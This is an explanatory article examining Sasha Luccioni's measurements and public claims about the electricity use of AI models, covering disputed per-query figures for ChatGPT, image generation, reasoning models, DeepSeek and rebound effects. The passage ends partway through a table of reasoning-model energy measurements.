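# Sasha Luccioni on AI's electricity and water use: her public claims, their sources and the disputes over them

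## Who Sasha Luccioni is and how she measures AI's energy use

Sasha Luccioni is a computer scientist in Montreal who measures how much electricity AI models use and the carbon emissions from generating it. She completed a doctorate at the Université du Québec à Montréal in 2018 and worked as an AI researcher at the bank Morgan Stanley until 2019. She left because AI's effect on emissions and water troubled her, according to *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability*, a profile on the sustainability news site Trellis. In 2021 she joined Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download, and became its AI and climate lead. In her TED talk *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, which went online in November 2023, she argued that speculation about AI ending humanity distracts from the harm it already does, such as emitting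 carbon, infringing copyrights and spreading biased information. The talk had passed a million views by January 2024, according to her website.

In May 2026, Luccioni launched a consultancy called Sustainable AI Group with Boris Gamazaychikov, who until then had been head of AI sustainability at the software company Salesforce. The two had already created the AI Energy Score, a public rating of the energy that open-weight models use on standard tasks, as Trellis' *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice* reported. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *This leading researcher wants to make the AI boom more sustainable* that the firm offers to analyze how efficient a client's AI tools are, run experiments for the client and help with internal policies. It plans to publish its findings, but only where the client approves.

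Luccioni has commercial interests in this subject. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it benefits from a finding that a small open model does the job with less energy. The consultancy sells advice on AI's footprint and has more to sell when more companies worry about it. Her advice suits both businesses. She told Goldman (2026), in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, that many business tasks don't need a huge general-purpose model and that companies should choose the simplest system that works. These interests don't make her measurements wrong, and they matter more for which comparisons she picks than for the readings themselves. She and her co-authors put the code and logs of their main study online, so anyone with the hardware can repeat it.

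### What an outsider can measure

Power is the rate at which energy is used. An LED bulb that draws 10 watts of power uses 10 watt-hours (Wh) of energy in an hour. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills, and a billion kilowatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit used for whole countries and industries.

An AI model uses energy at two stages, training and inference. Training is the computation that produces the model from data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, and a query is one such request together with its answer. Training uses a very large amount of energy once, while inference uses a tiny amount with every query. Any measurement also involves the model's size, which is its number of parameters (the values that training sets), and tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that text models read and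 write.

To measure inference, a researcher has to run the model on a machine whose electricity use she can track. She can do this with an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters, but not with ChatGPT, whose users can't see what chips produced the text, how many other people those chips were serving at that moment, or how large the model is. Luccioni told Gizmodo that she left OpenAI out of her best-known study because the company doesn't share data (*Generating AI Images Uses as Much Energy as Charging Your Phone*, December 2023). The same article states as fact that GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion parameters, but according to a footnote in the study, OpenAI never published the number.

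### BLOOM, a first measurement of a model in use

Her first detailed measurement of inference concerned BLOOM, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters that more than a thousand researchers built on a French public supercomputer. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (2023, first posted in November 2022), Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat calculated the training energy by multiplying the chips' 1,082,990 total hours of use by their rated maximum of 400 watts each, which gave 433,196 kWh. For inference, they tracked BLOOM for about 18 days as it answered requests from the public on a rented Google machine with 16 Nvidia A100 chips.

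The tracking tool was CodeCarbon, a free program Luccioni helped write. It runs alongside the model, logs the energy used by the graphics chips, processor and memory, and converts the total into carbon emissions based on the local grid's mix of power plants. Over the 18 days, it logged 914 kWh for 230,768 queries, or about 3.96 Wh per query.

Luccioni and colleagues estimated that roughly 75% of that energy went to keeping the model loaded in memory. In ten-minute stretches with no queries, the machine still used about 0.28 kWh, a steady draw of some 1.7 kilowatts, compared with an average of about 2.2 kilowatts over the whole period. The figure of 4 Wh per query is therefore largely a result of light traffic. The machine received 558 queries an hour on average, and with ten times as many, the energy used to keep the model loaded would have fallen from about 3 Wh per query to 0.3. The researchers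 warned that their setup doesn't represent every way of deploying a model. Using 4 Wh as the energy needed for a chatbot answer assumes that the chatbot has very few users.

### "Power Hungry Processing"

The study behind most of her press coverage is broader and more controlled. In *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell compared 88 models on ten tasks, from sorting text into categories to generating images. The final version was published at a conference in 2024. For each task, they took the eight most downloaded suitable models on Hugging Face, for a total of 80 specialized models. They added eight multi-purpose models, which can attempt several tasks from a written instruction.

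Each specialized model then ran 1,000 inferences, one after another, on each of three datasets. The researchers repeated every set ten times to measure how much the readings varied. Everything ran on a single A100 chip in an Amazon data center in Oregon, and CodeCarbon logged the energy use. The whole study used about 755 kWh.

"Power Hungry Processing" reported energy in kilowatt-hours per 1,000 inferences, which is the same number as watt-hours per inference. Text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, averaged 0.002 kWh per 1,000 inferences, and text generation averaged 0.047. Image generation averaged 2.9, about 60 times as much as text generation and more than 1,400 times as much as classification. This ordering makes sense because a classifier picks one of a few labels, while a text generator picks each token from a whole vocabulary and an image generator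 produces every pixel.

The phone-charge headlines came from the image-generation figure, but Luccioni and her co-authors found another result most compelling. Using a multi-purpose model for a narrow job takes far more energy than using a specialized one. On text classification, one small specialized model emitted 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 queries, while two of the multi-purpose models emitted 2.66 and 4.67 grams, roughly 8 and 15 times as much. The gap was narrower for summarization, 4 to 10 grams against 20 to 30, and seemed to come mostly from the size of the models. Luccioni's later advice to companies is based on these results, and they are decent evidence for it, but the accuracy results get less attention. In the classification test, the multi-purpose models were more accurate on average, and the specialized ones varied a good deal. A company that switches to a small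 model may therefore save energy but lose accuracy, and it has to test for that.

The paper also compares training with inference. The largest of the multi-purpose models with known training logs, which has seven billion parameters, took 51,686 kWh to train and another 7,571 kWh to fine-tune. Luccioni and colleagues calculate that about 593 million inferences would use the same amount of energy. A service with ten million users a day, each making one query, would reach that number in two months, while a model that few people use would never reach it. The press turned this into a general rule. A news story on the study, reprinted that April by the website Genetic Literacy Project (2024), states that most of the carbon footprint of large AI models comes from their use. That may well be true of popular models, but the industry figures for inference that Luccioni and colleagues cite measure different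 things and range from one third of the machine-learning carbon footprint at Meta to 80 or 90% of computing demand at Amazon's cloud service.

### The phone charge

The paper's most widely repeated comparison takes up one sentence. The least efficient image model used 11.49 Wh per image, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then put a smartphone charge at 12 Wh, so each image took 0.96 of a charge. In the first version, the authors wrote "nearly 1 charge per image generation" and noted that image models differ widely. The EPA later raised its figure to 22 Wh, so the authors changed the comparison to about half a charge in the final version, although their own measurement was the same.

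The choice of model matters even more than the choice of phone:

| Image model | Energy per image | Images per charge at 12 Wh | Images per charge at 22 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least efficient | 11.49 Wh | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Mean | 2.9 Wh | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Median | 1.35 Wh | 8.9 | 16 |

The study covered eight image models. If the mean is a plain average, the models used about 23.3 Wh in total to generate one image each. One model accounts for almost half of that, and the other seven average 1.7 Wh. The comparison "as much energy as charging your phone" was therefore true of one model out of eight, based on a phone-charging figure that the EPA soon replaced.

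The headlines of December 2023 had no room for this. Gizmodo applied the comparison to AI images in general, and MIT Technology Review ran nearly the same headline on December 1. Gizmodo's opening also has "ChatGPT's Dall-E and Midjourney" possibly producing more carbon than a four-mile drive. Further down, the story concedes that the researchers tested neither. It never mentions that the drive in the paper, 4.1 miles, stands for 1,000 images, so a reader would naturally take it to be one. (The paper's own numbers don't fit together perfectly here. It gives 1,594 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 images for the most carbon-intensive model, but 11.49 kWh on the Oregon grid, at the 297.6 grams per kWh that the authors state, would be about 3,400 grams.)

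Gizmodo doesn't quote Luccioni making the phone comparison. It quotes her more general statement that every query "comes with a cost to the planet". But she and her co-authors did write the sentence comparing the worst model to a phone, and the headline writers dropped the words "least efficient".

Two examples suggest that later coverage is mixed. The April 2024 reprint at Genetic Literacy Project still equated one image with a full phone charge, although the EPA had changed its figure for a charge. It also kept the worst case, with only the vague qualifier "a powerful AI model". TechRadar's *5 power-hungry appliances that use less energy than generating an image* puts a phone charge at 8.4 Wh, enough for about seven ChatGPT images at 1.2 Wh each. With the EPA's old and new figures, that makes three values for a phone charge, the highest more than two and a half times the lowest, so it is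 a poor unit of measurement and watt-hours are easier to check.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a newer source, allows such a check. Bahi gathered 134 published estimates of the energy of AI inference from 13 sources, without making new measurements, and recorded what each estimate counted: only the chips, or also the rest of the server, idle machines, and the building's cooling and power conversion. Bahi then scaled the estimates to a common basis, the server plus the building's overhead, and took a median for each task. The median for one image is 1.2 Wh, with a range from 0.63 to 13 Wh.

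This is close to Luccioni's median of 1.35 Wh and far below her worst case, but TokWatt is only partly independent of her, because her study is one of the two sources for its image estimates. The top of the range is evidently her 11.49 Wh multiplied by the 1.13 that Bahi uses to account for overhead. A value based on her figures would change when Bahi varies or removes the scaling, but the middle value stays the same, so it seems to come from the other source, an analysis by journalists at MIT Technology Review. That analysis is therefore a reasonably separate confirmation that generating an image with an ordinary open model uses a watt-hour or two. There is no such confirmation for classification, summarization and seven other basic tasks, because her paper is TokWatt's only source for them.

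A single modeling study by Nidhal Jegham and colleagues supplies 91 of the 134 rows of text estimates. Jegham now runs model testing at Luccioni's consultancy, according to a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review. The study is from 2025, before the firm existed. Bahi's selection rules limit its weight in the figure for short chat answers, but it supplies nine of the ten estimates behind the figure for reasoning models.

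### Why the results don't carry over to chatbots

The test that measured 0.047 Wh for text generation differed from a commercial service like ChatGPT in several ways. Some of these differences would make a ChatGPT answer use more energy than the test found, and others less, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for ChatGPT.

Two of them made the measured energy too high. First, the models handled requests one at a time, whereas a busy service groups many into a batch that the chip processes together, which uses less energy per request. Luccioni and colleagues chose this because real requests arrive unpredictably and are hard to group, but a company with millions of users can fill a batch far more easily than a researcher can. Second, the energy total included chips on the same machine that were idle during the test.

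Other differences made it too low. The text generators wrote ten tokens per answer, less than a full sentence, while Bahi assumes 250 to 500 tokens for a short chat answer. The models were also small. The largest of the multi-purpose ones had 11 billion parameters, one sixteenth as many as BLOOM, and the text generators included GPT-2, which was already outdated in 2023. The measurements also left out the cooling of the building. The models and the generation of chip they ran on are now at least three years old.

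No single factor corrects for all this, but comparing two of Bahi's values gives some idea of the net effect. Bahi puts Luccioni's ten-token answers at 0.053 Wh, after scaling, and a short answer from a current chatbot at 0.34 Wh, though the second figure rests partly on disputed estimates for ChatGPT. The chatbot answer uses about six times as much energy but is 25 to 50 times as long. The small models in the study therefore use several times as much energy per token as the commercial service, presumably because the service benefits from batching and better hardware. As a result, Luccioni's figure would understate a chatbot's energy use if left unchanged and overstate it if multiplied up by the length of the answer.

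## How much energy a ChatGPT query uses

Reporters have mostly cited a figure of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni had no part in producing that figure and has since tried to discredit it.

### Where 3 Wh came from

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, trace the claim to John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hennessy told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model, the type of model behind ChatGPT, would "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". Google had put the average search at 0.3 Wh in a 2009 blog post. Alex de Vries, a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, multiplied that by 10 in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023), a commentary for the journal *Joule*, and got about 3 Wh.

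Luccioni and her co-authors object that Hennessy had no connection to OpenAI or to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI's computing power, and that the search figure was 16 years old. They don't mention that Hennessy was most likely talking about money, since the Reuters headline was about a "billion-dollar search problem". Ten times the cost needn't mean ten times the electricity.

But de Vries also reached nearly the same number with another calculation, which Luccioni and colleagues don't mention. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers, with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, to run ChatGPT. At 6.5 kilowatts per server around the clock, they would use about 564,000 kWh a day, or 2.9 Wh for each of 195 million daily queries. De Vries writes "at most", presumably because the calculation assumes every server runs at full power all the time.

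De Vries's commentary also cites Luccioni's measurement of BLOOM, which used 3.96 Wh per query. He calculates that putting an AI answer into every Google search would take 6.9 to 8.9 Wh per search, and writes that this "aligns with" the BLOOM figure. The two don't align very well, since BLOOM's figure is about half of his estimate and was high mainly because so few people were using the model.

Luccioni's account is incomplete because it leaves out SemiAnalysis's attempt to count servers and traces the claim only to a secondhand remark multiplied by a figure from an old blog post. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, criticizes the SemiAnalysis estimate for a different reason: it assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output per query. The output alone would be a 1,500-word essay, whereas answers in a large dataset of chatbot conversations average under 300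 tokens.

### A hundred news articles

To see how far the claim had spread, Luccioni's team examined 100 articles that Google News returned for the search "ChatGPT energy consumption", all published by April 11, 2025. Fifty-three gave the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a Google search. Another 22 gave a different precise number for ChatGPT, probably derived from the same 3 Wh. The team counts all 75 as passing on an estimate without mentioning uncertainty or citing a source. Only five articles called for transparency or caution.

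The search terms favor articles that contain a number, so the percentages don't describe coverage of AI in general. The categories are also a little too neat. If 53 and 22 make up the whole 75, no article in either group gave a figure with a caveat, and any that did must be among the five. Only one co-author sorted the articles. The study is good evidence that a single number dominated the coverage, but weaker evidence of how carelessly each reporter handled it.

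Like people who find the worry about ChatGPT exaggerated, Luccioni is correcting an overestimate here. She and her co-authors argue that such overestimates also hurt AI developers and make them even less willing to publish their data.

"Misinformation by Omission" criticizes errors that make AI look better for the climate as well as errors that make it look worse. It finds no detailed calculation behind the Boston Consulting Group's claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10%. It also disputes the older claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars in their lifetimes, which nine of the 100 articles repeated. That number comes from a 2019 study led by Emma Strubell, who is also a co-author of the paper. It was for an unusually large job, an automated search for a better model design, not for ordinary training.

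Here too, the account omits a later figure from Google researchers, who put the actual emissions of that search at 3.2 tons, 88 times less than Strubell's 284. Luccioni and Strubell knew of this figure because they had discussed it on Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models* (2023). Strubell replied there that the estimate was explicitly for other hardware and another electricity supply. The paper does note that some newer models have produced more emissions than the five cars anyway. Meta reports 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 family.

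### The lower figures

In February 2025, Epoch AI recalculated the energy of a ChatGPT query from the amount of computation. Its model was GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. Epoch AI assumed that 100 billion of its parameters are active at a time. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so an answer of 500 tokens takes

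500 × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion operations.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed it would produce the answer in a tenth of a second. In practice, chips answering queries reach perhaps a tenth of their maximum speed, so the answer takes one chip about a second. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, the chip draws up to 1,500 watts, and on average perhaps 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. The answer therefore uses about 0.29 Wh.

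Epoch AI's estimate is a tenth of the old one mainly because it assumes answers a quarter as long and a model with 100 billion active parameters instead of 175 billion. Together these assumptions account for a factor of seven, and a newer chip lowers the estimate further. Part of the fall therefore reflects real progress since early 2023, and part corrects a bad guess about the length of answers. Epoch AI describes its assumptions as pessimistic, but says that other reasonable ones would give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

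In August 2025, Google reported that it had measured the median text query to its Gemini apps at 0.24 Wh, counting the chips, the servers around them, idle machines and the building's overhead. Bahi notes in TokWatt that the figure is 0.10 Wh when counting only active chips on busy machines in Google's most efficient data centers.

Google also reported that the energy used by its median query had fallen 33-fold in a year. That implies a median of about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above the 3 Wh that the press was quoting for ChatGPT at the time. Google's figure is for Gemini, which may have differed a great deal from ChatGPT then, but it is still a reason to be careful about calling 3 Wh a myth. It may have been a fair guess for 2023 that reporters kept repeating after the systems had changed.

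### Altman's 0.34 Wh

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post on June 10, 2025, that the average query uses about 0.34 Wh, or what an oven would use in a little over one second. He didn't explain how OpenAI had arrived at the figure.

Luccioni dismissed Altman's figure. "He could have pulled that out of his ass," she told WIRED, in Taft's *How Much Energy Does AI Use?* (2025). Altman didn't define an average query or say whether the figure covers image generation, cooling or training. Taft attributes these objections to "experts" and doesn't quote Luccioni making them, but presents her dismissal as following from them. OpenAI didn't answer WIRED's request for more information. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, lists similar gaps and adds that it isn't clear which of OpenAI's models Altman meant.

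The number is still well supported. Bahi finds that five estimates for the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large commercial system, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh per query. They come from Altman, Google, Epoch AI, a modeling study by Jegham and colleagues, and *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues. The last study comes from Microsoft, which isn't neutral about OpenAI, but the other four estimates don't depend on it.

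Bahi's own value for a short chat answer is also 0.34 Wh, but this shouldn't count as further support. It is the median of seven estimates, so it must be one of them, most likely Altman's.

Given all this, Altman probably didn't invent the number, but it is still unclear what he was averaging, and that matters. If nine queries in ten use 0.34 Wh and the tenth, about a long document, uses 2.9 Wh (Bahi's value for that task), the median is 0.34 Wh but the mean is 0.60 Wh. Altman's figure is impressively low if it is a mean over everything people do with ChatGPT, but about what one would expect if it describes a typical short text query. In the second case, it would be of little use for estimating OpenAI's total consumption.

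Google did say that it was using a median, and drew criticism for it. In *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, an essay from August 2025, the climate writer Ketan Joshi objects that Google's own paper describes a skewed distribution in which a small share of queries uses a disproportionate amount of energy. A median hides those queries, and Google published neither the mean nor any figures for images and video. Bahi's values for other tasks give an idea of how much a figure for short answers leaves out:

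| Task | Energy | Range | Multiple of a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh | 3.6 |
| Longer answer, about 1,000 tokens each way | 2.3 Wh | 0.97–3.2 Wh | 7 |
| Chat over a document of 10,000 tokens | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh | 8.5 |
| Input of 100,000 tokens | 40 Wh | one estimate | 120 |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | 360 |
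| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 440 |

A coding agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, rereading its growing notes at each step. The estimate of its energy use is among the least certain, because it comes from one analyst and no company has published a measurement.

These figures all exclude the energy used for training. Epoch AI reports that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, roughly 50 million kWh in total. If GPT-4o answered all of ChatGPT's roughly one billion daily messages for the nine months it had then been available, training would add about 0.2 Wh to each. For the older GPT-4, Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, estimates that training added 1 Wh per query, up from his first guess of 0.3 Wh. Training can therefore use more energy per query than answering does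 if the developer replaces the model before people have used it enough.

### Does personal use matter?

Masley is the best-known defender of the view that individuals needn't worry about the environmental effects of using ChatGPT. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, he starts from 0.3 Wh per query and adds idle chips, cooling, training, hardware manufacture and data transmission. He puts the total at 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide, about 1/150,000 of what an average American causes in a day. Skipping one flight to Europe saves as much carbon dioxide as skipping ten million queries. Masley answers the objection that a query takes ten times as much energy as a search by saying that ten times a tiny amount can still be tiny. He answers the objection that small amounts add up by saying that all other emissions add up too, so a tiny share of each person's emissions remains a tiny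 share of the world's.

The arithmetic for text chat is hard to fault. Even at 1.3 Wh per query, which includes Masley's higher figure for training, ten queries a day would use 13 Wh, while the average US household uses over 28,000 Wh a day. Willison (2025) notes that Hannah Ritchie, head of research at the data website Our World in Data, went through the numbers and also stopped worrying.

The argument applies to less of what people do with AI than it did in 2025. Masley concedes that video is different. *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* discusses the magazine's example of a charity runner who asks a chatbot 15 questions and makes ten images and three short videos, using 2.9 kWh in total. The videos account for 98% of that, and Masley complains, with some justification, that the magazine let readers blame the chatbot. Agents are a newer exception. Ten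 agent tasks a day at Bahi's figure of 150 Wh each would use 1,500 Wh, about 5% of that household's electricity, which is not negligible.

In his post on the magazine's report, Masley quotes Luccioni but criticizes how the journalists framed their numbers, not her. Epoch AI names her when explaining why the BLOOM figure is too high for a commercial service, as she had warned herself. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy institute at Cambridge, sees little sense in discouraging ChatGPT use on environmental grounds. The same article names Luccioni as one of the researchers the public has to rely on while companies disclose so little.

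Luccioni comes closest to replying in *The hidden environmental costs of a single AI prompt*, an episode of the podcast Masters of Scale. She describes a "disconnect" in people who say they care about climate change and try not to fly, and the episode then discusses using generative AI more selectively in everyday life. If she means that chatbot use belongs on the same list as flying, Masley's numbers are evidence against that. A stronger answer would be that she mostly advises companies. An employer that chooses a model for thousands of staff, or runs agents all day, makes a much larger decision than someone asking ChatGPT for a recipe. Replying to Masley by name, Joshi similarly argues that a single query is small, but that companies build AI into products whether or not users ask for it, and that the total is what affects the climate.

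In 2023, Luccioni objected to a calculation by Bill Tomlinson, Don Patterson and Andrew Torrance that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon than a person does when writing a page of text. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the result on X. According to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT energy consumption study sparks debate among experts* (2023), the researchers calculated the human figure by taking a person's annual emissions, 15 tons for an American, and assigning a share to the time it takes to write the page.

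Luccioni told VentureBeat, in *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?*, that one can't attribute the footprint of someone's whole life to their profession, and that "you can't compare humans to objects". Her first point is decisive, because a writer who hands a page to ChatGPT still eats, heats a home and drives to the shops, so almost none of the writer's emissions go away. The second is less convincing, because a comparison can be fair if it counts only what changes. Masley, for example, says a query emits about as much as a minute of laptop use, so it reduces emissions if it saves the writer more than a minute at the computer and the writer then switches the computer off.

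### The demand for disclosure

On the 2023 podcast, Luccioni defended researchers' estimates, saying companies left them no choice: "we make these estimates because there is no information available". But in May 2025 she told MIT Technology Review that "we should stop trying to reverse-engineer numbers based on hearsay", and called for more pressure on companies to share the real ones. The history of the 3 Wh figure explains the change, but Epoch AI's estimate is a good argument against her new position. Epoch AI used public information and some guesses, and came within about 25% of what Google measured for a similar product half a year later.

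Masley also disputes the magazine's claim that outsiders have "little to go on". Masley calculates that if Microsoft and OpenAI had 800,000 H100-class chips, all running at their rated 700 watts and only answering a billion ChatGPT queries a day, each query would use 13.4 Wh, so the true figure must be lower. That upper limit should be about 29 Wh, because Masley leaves out the servers and buildings. Outsiders can therefore rule out higher figures, but neither limit is low enough to decide between 0.3 and 3 Wh.

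"Misinformation by Omission" documents how little companies publish. Gamazaychikov, who did this part of the work, sorted 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025 into three groups. Some developers reported energy or emissions directly. Others published enough, such as the computation used in training or the model's parameters, for outsiders to make an estimate. The rest did neither. Direct reporting peaked in 2022, at only 10% of that year's models, then fell sharply as commercial models became dominant. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models were in the group with no disclosure.

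The team then looked at usage on OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens there went through models with no environmental disclosure, 14% through models that allow an estimate and 2% through the one model among the top 20 whose developer had reported its impact directly. Luccioni and colleagues conclude that most people who use language models know nothing about their environmental impact. That is surely true, but OpenRouter's customers aren't typical users. The share of tokens going through models with no disclosure would probably be even higher for the general public, most of whom use ChatGPT.

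Developers have disclosed slightly more since then. Altman's figure and Google's study came out after the team had collected its data. In July 2025, the French developer Mistral AI published a life-cycle analysis of one of its models, which included emissions and water use but not energy per answer. As of October 2026, Bahi had found no other developers with per-query figures.

In the 2025 paper, Luccioni and colleagues wanted lawmakers to require detailed reports from AI companies, broken down by model. They also wanted buyers to write disclosure into their contracts and ask for an AI Energy Score or an equivalent. A year later she put more weight on buyers. She told Goldman that the AI market "doesn't distinguish between green and not green", and that this could change if enough customers considered the difference when buying.

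A buyer can insist on a rating only if the seller has one. Developers of closed models have to opt in to the AI Energy Score, and Luccioni said in 2025 that few had. A company that made the score a strict condition would have excluded most of the leading models. In the Trellis profile, she says customers should ask together and use the competition between developers, since Anthropic or Google may be able to provide the numbers if OpenAI can't. Of those three, only Google has published a measurement that states what it counts, and that measurement covers only text.

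## DeepSeek and the energy cost of reasoning models

The Chinese company DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so outsiders can measure their energy use. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes long intermediate text before it answers. R1 appeared to rival American models at a fraction of the cost, and a week later big technology companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value.

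### Cheap training and the demand for electricity

If AI needed much less computing power than investors had assumed, it would also need less electricity. E&E News reported DeepSeek's claim that its model used roughly 10 to 40 times less energy than similar American technology. Travis Miller, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, wrote that data centers would still increase electricity demand, but by less than market valuations suggested. Energy markets soon adjusted, according to the think tank Brookings.

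The best-known evidence of savings concerned training. The Verge reported that DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, with about 2,000 chips, while competitors needed 16,000 or more. DeepSeek put the cost at under $6 million. The engineer Deming Chen finds this figure plausible in the University of Illinois' *Why DeepSeek could be good news for energy consumption*, but only because the figure covers one model and excludes all the earlier work that led to it.

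Training that uses less energy may not lower the total energy per message if answers get longer. For GPT-4o, training energy comes to about 0.2 Wh per message over its first nine months, and each answer takes 0.29 Wh, for a total of 0.49 Wh. Cutting the training energy to a tenth would lower the total to 0.31 Wh, but if answers then became twice as long, it would rise to 0.60 Wh, more than at the start.

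### The 40-prompt test

MIT Technology Review made this argument on January 31, 2025, in *DeepSeek might not be such good news for energy after all*. The article's numbers came from Scott Chamberlin, who had built tools at Microsoft and Intel to measure the environmental impact of computing. Chamberlin ran 40 prompts through a smaller version of R1 and through a Meta model of the same size. The two were about equally efficient, but DeepSeek's model produced much longer answers and used 87% more energy overall.

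Luccioni, who didn't run this test, told the magazine that if other developers widely copied DeepSeek, "inference energy usage would skyrocket". She also warned that if every new model reasoned this way, it would cancel out any efficiency gains.

The test is weak evidence about DeepSeek for several reasons. Chamberlin used only forty prompts and tested a smaller version of R1, not the full model. DeepSeek made the smaller versions by training existing models from Meta and Alibaba on R1's answers. A version the same size as a Meta model is therefore probably a Meta model underneath, which would explain why the two were equally efficient. The test also compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one, so it mostly measured the effect of reasoning on energy use, not the effect of DeepSeek's design. It didn't measure whether the longer answers were better, either, and the ordinary model's lower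 energy use is no advantage on a math problem that only the reasoning model solves.

The full R1's design does save energy. The model has 671 billion parameters, divided into groups called experts, but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. By the rule of two operations per active parameter, it performs about 74 billion operations per token, compared with 140 billion for an ordinary model with 70 billion parameters. Singh, a researcher who spoke to The Verge, compares the model to a customer service firm that is selective about which experts it calls on. DeepSeek also compresses the data the model stores about earlier text, which saves energy during inference.

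Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) take a less favorable view of R1 in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. They grant that training took relatively little energy, but point out that DeepSeek relied on text generated by earlier models, whose training also used energy. They add that a model of almost 700 billion parameters needs several chips just to hold it in memory. The energy those chips use matters for an organization with few users, as BLOOM showed, but a busy service spreads it over many queries. Their strongest point is that R1 writes much longer answers, which Chamberlin's test supports.

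Luccioni's warning about adoption was accurate. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reported that nearly all leading developers were working on reasoning models by December 2025. It is less clear that energy use per query rose generally, since Google measured only 0.24 Wh for its median text query that year.

### Rebound effects and Jevons' paradox

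Luccioni's paper with Strubell and Crawford, first posted in January 2025, is mainly about the broader problem of rebound effects, the extra use that follows when something becomes more efficient or cheaper. If a new chip halves the energy used per query but people then make 50% more queries, total energy use falls only to 75% of what it was, so the rebound cancels half of the saving. If people make more than twice as many queries, the total rises. Such a rise is called Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist who observed that coal consumption grew as industry learned to use coal more efficiently.

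In a direct rebound, people use more of the product that became cheaper. In an indirect rebound, the saving leads them to use more of something else, as when a driver spends the money saved by a more economical car on a flight. As an AI example, Luccioni and colleagues cite speakers and refrigerators with AI functions, which people may buy to replace working devices. They also point out that Apple's AI features ran only on its newest phones.

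The paper's evidence for a direct rebound in AI is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although the chips had become more efficient. Data centers also lost less energy to cooling and power conversion, yet their total consumption rose. This shows that efficiency gains haven't stopped the growth, but not that they caused it. People might have wanted ChatGPT just as much if the chips hadn't improved, in which case consumption would have grown even faster without the gains. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the new use came from lower costs, which it would need to do to show that the rebound exceeds the saving.

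Usage can also have to grow a great deal before it outweighs an efficiency gain. After Google's 33-fold reduction in energy per median query, the total energy used by such queries would rise only if their number grew more than 33-fold. That rise would be an example of Jevons' paradox only if the reduction had caused the growth in queries.

Luccioni and colleagues are fairly open about these limits. They call an overall increase "highly plausible" rather than proven, and cite the economist Steve Sorrell's criticism that the paradox oversimplifies cause and effect. They also note that dot-com-era forecasts of soaring computer energy use proved wrong, partly because data centers became much more efficient. The paper gives good reasons not to assume that efficiency alone will solve the problem, but only weak evidence that it makes the problem worse.

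Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had fewer doubts and drew the opposite conclusion. As technology stocks fell in January 2025, he wrote on X "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would soar as it became cheaper. That would benefit Microsoft, which sells computing power. By November, Metz and Bass report, he was also saying that the industry had to earn "social permission to consume energy".

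Developers of reasoning models can use efficiency gains to run more computation per answer, so energy use can rise even if people don't ask more questions.

### The study behind "30 times more"

Luccioni and Gamazaychikov measured the energy use of reasoning models in December 2025 for their AI Energy Score. The rating had started that February with 166 models and ten tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*. It gives each model one to five stars, with five for those that use the least energy on a task. For text generation, it compares models only with others that need similar hardware.

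The December study tested 40 open-weight models with the same 1,000 prompts on the same hardware. The prompts ranged from questions about Super Bowl winners to complex math problems. According to Metz and Bass (2025), responses took 30 times more energy on average with reasoning than without it. Bloomberg's first version of their article, from December 4, gave the figure as 100 times. The version Fortune carried a day later gives 30 and doesn't mention the change.

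Metz and Bass give totals for 1,000 prompts, as does the AI Energy Score leaderboard. Dividing by 1,000 gives the energy per query:

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (Alibaba) | 0.6 billion | 0.012 Wh | 0.55 Wh | 46 |
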